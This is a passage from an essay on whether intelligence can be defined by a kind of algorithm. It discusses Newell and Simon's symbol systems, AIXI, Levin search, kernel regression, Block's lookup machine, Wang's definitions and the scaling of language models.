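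One could also object that the goals in the proof are effectively questions about probabilities, so it isn't surprising that the answers reveal the probabilities. Few people would have a goal like making a door open at most seven times out of ten. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of simple tasks would probably have the same consequence, but they leave identifying them to later work.

The orbit network doesn't contradict the theorem, because it took no actions and had only one task, and it did badly when Vafa and colleagues gave it new ones. A learner can be very good at one kind of prediction without representing the forces behind what it predicts, but an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must contain the probabilities that govern its environment. How accurately it must contain them depends on how deep the goals are and how well it achieves them. This supports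 a version of the fifth step for broad agents, in which the resemblance is in information and not in mechanism. The goals needn't be human ones, since the theorem applies to any environment that meets its assumptions.

Even an agent that could achieve every goal in its environment might not know what causes what. Suppose a barometer's needle drops whenever a storm is near, and the agent can't touch the barometer. It can plan around storms without knowing whether the storm moves the needle or the needle causes the storm. In an earlier paper, Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent does need to know such causes if it has to adapt to a wide range of changes in the environment itself, such as somebody breaking the barometer.

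## Defining intelligence by a kind of algorithm

An agent that can achieve many different goals must contain information about its environment, but it could process that information in many ways. Some people have tried to define intelligence by how a system processes information. If one kind of algorithm made a system intelligent, we could recognise intelligence without first choosing a domain. The sixth step of the argument, that no class of algorithms is intelligent as such, would then be false.

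### Symbols, AIXI and search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, thought that intelligence requires a machine that manipulates symbols. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) calls such a machine a physical symbol system. Its symbols are physical patterns, such as marks on paper or charges in a chip, which combine into expressions that the machine can create, change, copy and destroy. An expression designates an object if the machine can use it to affect the object or to act in a way that depends on the object. In a delivery robot, for example, an entry for a parcel designates the parcel if changing the entry changes where the parcel goes. Some expressions designate processes, which the machine can carry out, as a computer does when it runs a program from memory.

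Their hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This means that every generally intelligent system will turn out to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough physical symbol system could be made generally intelligent by organising it in the right way. They compare the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, from which doctors learned what sort of cause to look for, and they accept that evidence could prove it false. They support it with twenty years of programs that played games, solved puzzles and scheduled work, and with psychologists' success in modelling human problem-solving as symbol manipulation.

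Newell and Simon measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve its ends despite the difficulties its environment presents. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is a claim about what kind of machine can have that ability, not strictly a definition of intelligence. Under the hypothesis, a computer without a program has the means for intelligence but is not yet intelligent.

In an online debate about artificial general intelligence, one participant proposed a stricter definition, that an agent is intelligent only to the degree that it approximates AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent that considers every computable environment. The participant recommended this definition as a way to avoid judging machines by human standards. An opponent objected that a definition is empty if nobody can build the thing it describes. The participant replied that an approximation can be good enough, just as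 a cook told to count out half a cup of water one molecule at a time would use a measuring cup and still bake a good cake.

A third proposal comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, one of the first people to argue that neural networks would keep improving as they grew. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, from August 2024, Branwen describes all intelligence as search over Turing machines, or programs. On this view, a learner searches through more and longer programs and applies the ones that work in each case. A more intelligent learner differs only in having more computing power for the search. He compares this to a new graphics chip, which can train a much smarter network than an old chip can, but only because it multiplies numbers faster. The old chip could run the finished network and get the same results more slowly.

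Branwen says in the same answer that "there is no general master algorithm", only a huge number of special cases that brains and networks learn. He therefore accepts something close to the sixth step, though people sometimes quote the passage above as if it identified the algorithm of intelligence.

### Classes that are too wide

Newell and Simon describe a physical symbol system as an instance of a universal machine, which can run any program if it has enough memory. Such a machine can run a learner that predicts the label it has seen most often, one that predicts the opposite label, or one that always predicts "heads". So if every programmed computer is a physical symbol system, the class contains learners with every computable bias, and knowing that a system belongs to the class doesn't help us predict which problems it will solve.

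They would reply that their hypothesis goes beyond universality because it makes a claim about the architecture of intelligent systems. That is fair, but it makes it harder to say what belongs to the class. A computer that runs a neural network manipulates symbols, yet the network's weights may not designate anything. If we count the computer as the system, the success of any program it runs, including a neural network, supports the hypothesis. If we count only the network, it may be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires symbols. This narrower reading is more informative because it could be false, but it still can't serve as a definition, since a payroll program manipulates symbols that designate employees and nobody thinks it is intelligent.

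AIXI is a single agent once we have chosen a reference machine, so the class looks much narrower, but the word "approximates" widens it again. The participant in the debate counted the human brain as an approximation of AIXI, although nobody has shown that brains weigh up every possible program. Approximating AIXI must then mean getting similar results, so the definition depends on how well an agent does, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, rather than how it works. If we required similar steps instead, a program that did exactly what AIXI does with every environment of up to 20 bits would be closer to AIXI than any person, even though it couldn't do everyday tasks such as cooking dinner.

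### The order of the search

According to Newell and Simon, solving a problem requires a generator to produce candidate solutions and a test to recognise a correct one. For the equation 7X + 3 = 4X + 3,003, one generator tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and finds the answer, 1,000, on its 1,001st attempt. Another subtracts 4X from both sides, subtracts 3, and divides by 3, reaching the answer in three steps. Newell and Simon say the second generator is intelligent because it uses information about the form of the equation.

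A good representation can remove the need to search. One example is the problem of whether 31 tiles, each the size of two neighbouring squares, can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners missing. Trying one arrangement after another could take a very long time. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each tile covers one square of each colour, so the tiles cannot cover the board.

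Newell and Simon conclude that intelligence, for a system with limited resources, consists in choosing wisely what to do next. They don't measure it by the amount of search, and they report that the strongest chess players seldom consider more than a hundred branches, while some programs considered a million or more. They add that if solutions lay at random among the candidates, no system could be more intelligent than another at finding them, only luckier. Wolpert and Macready proved a theorem to much the same effect two decades later. Newell and Simon therefore held both that intelligence requires a physical symbol system and that such a system is useless without a pattern it can detect.

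Every search has to try candidates in some order, or give some of them more time than others, and this is an inductive bias. Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, is a precise example. It runs all programs side by side and tests what they produce. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the total time, so a program of 100 bits gets about one part in 2^100. If that program would solve the problem in t steps, the whole search needs about 2^100 × t steps. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* points out that this factor may be huge but doesn't grow with the size of the problem. In that limited sense, the search is as fast as the best program for solving it.

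The table shows how long the search takes to find a program that solves its problem in 1,000 steps, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| Length of the solution program | Time the search needs |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | 40 million billion years |

If we add a command to the programming language that carries out most of the steps in a 100-bit solution, the solution may shrink to 20 bits. Levin's algorithm is the same in both cases, but it can find the 20-bit solution in a second, while finding the 100-bit one would take too long to be practical.

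*Goedel Machines* calls the probabilities that set these shares the "initial bias". *The New AI* defines a search as bias-optimal if, in any given total time, it finds every solution that runs within its own share of that time. For example, a bias-optimal search given an hour will find a solution with a prior probability of 1% if that solution runs in 36 seconds or less. Such a search makes the best use of a bias, but someone still has to supply the bias.

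Branwen's account of intelligence leaves out the order in which a search tries candidates. In Levin's search, doubling the computing power lets a learner find solutions one bit longer, so a billion times as much adds only 30 bits. GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, is far too large to find this way. Its developers instead repeatedly adjusted the weights in whatever direction reduced the error, which skips nearly all the candidates. Any explanation of why this works for language has to mention the network's design, the training procedure and the patterns in the text. If Branwen counts all of this as search, the class of search algorithms again includes everything.

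His remarks on evolution fit the third step of the argument better than his definition does. He says that when an animal's surroundings never change, genes that hard-wire the right small program do better than a slow, resource-intensive and unreliable search, and that this is why human-level intelligence rarely evolves. Whether search is worthwhile therefore depends on the animal's niche.

### One bias, two algorithms

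Levin's search can have many biases, and different algorithms can also have the same bias. Suppose a learner predicts a quantity by multiplying two measurements by two weights and adding the results. It has seen one example, with measurements of 1 and 2 and a correct answer of 10. Many pairs of weights fit, such as 10 and 0. If the learner starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error, it always moves the second weight twice as far as the first, because the second measurement is twice as large. It ends with weights of 2 and 4. For a new case with measurements of 4 and 3, it predicts 2 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 20.

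Another learner has no weights and instead stores the example. It measures the similarity of two cases by multiplying their corresponding measurements and adding the products. The new case has a similarity of 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 to the stored case, which has a similarity of 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 to itself. This learner also predicts 20, which is 10/5 times the stored answer. The two learners will agree on every new case.

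The second method is a simple form of kernel regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to stored examples. Mathematicians have proved a similar equivalence for neural networks that start with suitably scaled random weights and are trained in small steps to reduce squared error. As the layers of such a network get wider without limit, its predictions approach those of kernel regression with a particular measure of similarity, apart from a contribution from the starting weights. The equivalence is exact only in the limit, and networks of ordinary width can depart from it because training also changes the features they detect.

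If intelligence required adjusting weights, the first learner would be intelligent and the second, kernel regression, would not, even though both draw the same conclusions from the same examples. The two may need different amounts of computation, since kernel regression has to compare each new case with its stored examples. That difference could matter if intelligence includes efficiency, but it is a difference in performance and gives no reason to favour one kind of algorithm for its own sake.

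### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that identical behaviour does not guarantee equal intelligence. He imagines a machine that converses by typing for up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one party always replies sensibly. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. For each later reply, it searches for conversations that begin with everything typed so far. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would answer any question as sensibly as a person.

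He compares it to a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and uses each grandmaster's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his play is no evidence that he is intelligent. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it beforehand.

This challenges the six-step argument more seriously than any of the proposed definitions do. A machine that responds to every possible conversation as a person would has the same inductive bias as that person, at least for an hour. It even seems to learn, because the list includes conversations in which somebody teaches it a new game. If the person is intelligent and the machine isn't, the third step is wrong to claim that intelligence consists only in having a bias that suits a domain.

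One could reply that "intelligent" has two senses. Block says he means something like the possession of thought or reason, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter, who want to measure success, can accept that the machine doesn't think and still give it a high score. On this reply, the third step holds if "intelligent" means competent, but not for everything people mean by the word.

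Even so, Block's machine doesn't show that intelligence requires a particular kind of algorithm. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work by very different mechanisms, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He concludes only that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behaviour. The machine lacks a "richness" that may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, and Block admits he can't say much more about it.

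Newell and Simon say that the task of intelligence is to prevent the amount of search from exploding, so a more specific definition could require an intelligent system to reply sensibly without such an explosion. Block answers that people may not qualify if this means avoiding the explosion altogether, because our own methods may only delay it. If delaying it for long enough is sufficient, some version of his machine may qualify. He also describes a computer that predicts a philosopher's replies by calculating the path of every particle in her body. The calculation needn't explode, yet Block thinks that the computer wouldn't be doing philosophy. This example is less convincing than the first, because the computer simulates everything that happens in her brain, and one could argue that her thinking occurs in the simulation.

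The list couldn't exist in practice. Block estimates that it would contain 10^1,500 conversations, using a deliberately rough figure of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences. He also describes a more compact version that stores one reply to each possible sequence of remarks, but even if every atom in the observable universe could store a trillion bits, there would be room only for sequences of up to about six remarks. Block replies, correctly, that a machine need only be conceivable to refute a claim about what "intelligent" means. The size of the list still matters for judging real machines, because a system that fits in a building and can sensibly discuss almost anything for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

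### Five ways to compare a computer with a person

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang sorts definitions of intelligence into five types by what a computer has to share with a person. He represents the computer and the person each by a stream of inputs, a stream of internal states and a stream of actions. We can apply the five types to Block's machine, given a long enough list, and to one of the Martians.

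| Type of definition | What has to be similar | Block's machine | Martian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and actions | Fails | Fails |
| Behaviour | Inputs and actions | Passes | Passes |
| Capability | Solutions to certain problems | Passes | Passes |
| Function | The mapping from a problem to its solution | Passes | Passes |
| Principle | The mapping from a whole history of inputs to a whole course of action | Passes | Passes |

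The results for function and principle follow from Wang's formulas for them, which contain only mappings. Two mappings are the same if they give the same output for every input, however one computes them. The results may look surprising because function and principle both seem to concern what happens inside the system. None of the five formulas gives Block's verdict that the Martian is intelligent and the machine isn't.

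Definitions by structure come closest to defining intelligence by a kind of algorithm, and Wang criticises them as too human-centred. He says that building something that flies is a different goal from building something that flies like a bird. Definitions by capability have the opposite fault, because they include methods that people don't usually call intelligent, such as trying every possibility. That criticism also applies to Levin's search and AIXI.

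Wang favours defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". This does give Block's verdict, because the machine has an answer ready for everything and never has to adapt, while the Martians presumably do. It would also exclude AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and is the most intelligent agent possible under another definition. Wang's definition doesn't single out an algorithm either. It relates a system to its surroundings, because whether the system's knowledge is insufficient depends on the problems it faces.

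### Next words and larger networks

Predicting the next word doesn't rule out intelligence, though people often say that a language model can't be intelligent because that is all it does. Their argument, like Block's, infers a lack of intelligence from the way a system works. But Block describes a mechanism in detail, while "predicts the next word" describes only the form of the output. We can write down the probability of each word given the words before it for anything that produces text one word after another. That includes a person at a keyboard, a language model, Block's machine and a program that types at random, so the description fits both intelligent and unintelligent systems.

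A model that only predicts the next word may still compute its answers. To continue "48 plus 77 is" with 125, it might have stored the sum, or it might carry digits as a schoolchild does. A table of sums for all pairs of numbers below a thousand has a million entries and is useless for longer numbers, while carrying works for numbers of any length. Researchers can tell the two methods apart by asking for longer sums or by examining the network. If a model's answers turned out to be passages copied from its training text, Block's argument would apply to them because they were copied, but a next-word predictor needn't copy.

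The opposite inference starts from the success of scaling, the practice of training larger networks on more data with more computing power. Branwen had assumed that better AI would require deep new insights into algorithms. He treated GPT-3 as the crucial test of scaling. If scaling didn't work, GPT-3 should have been unimpressive despite being much larger than GPT-2. Its performance convinced him that intelligence might just be a lot of computing power applied to a lot of data.

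The result is good evidence that one broad method can replace many hand-made ones when data are plentiful. This agrees with Griffiths's point that a learner with plenty of data can manage with weaker biases. The result doesn't show that the method, or search in general, is intelligent in itself. If we trained the same network with the same computing power to predict coin tosses, it would still be wrong half the time. GPT-2 and GPT-3 also had nearly the same design, and their developers trained them in much the same way on human-written text. The comparison varied the amount of search but hardly changed its order, so it couldn't show how much of the success was due to that order.
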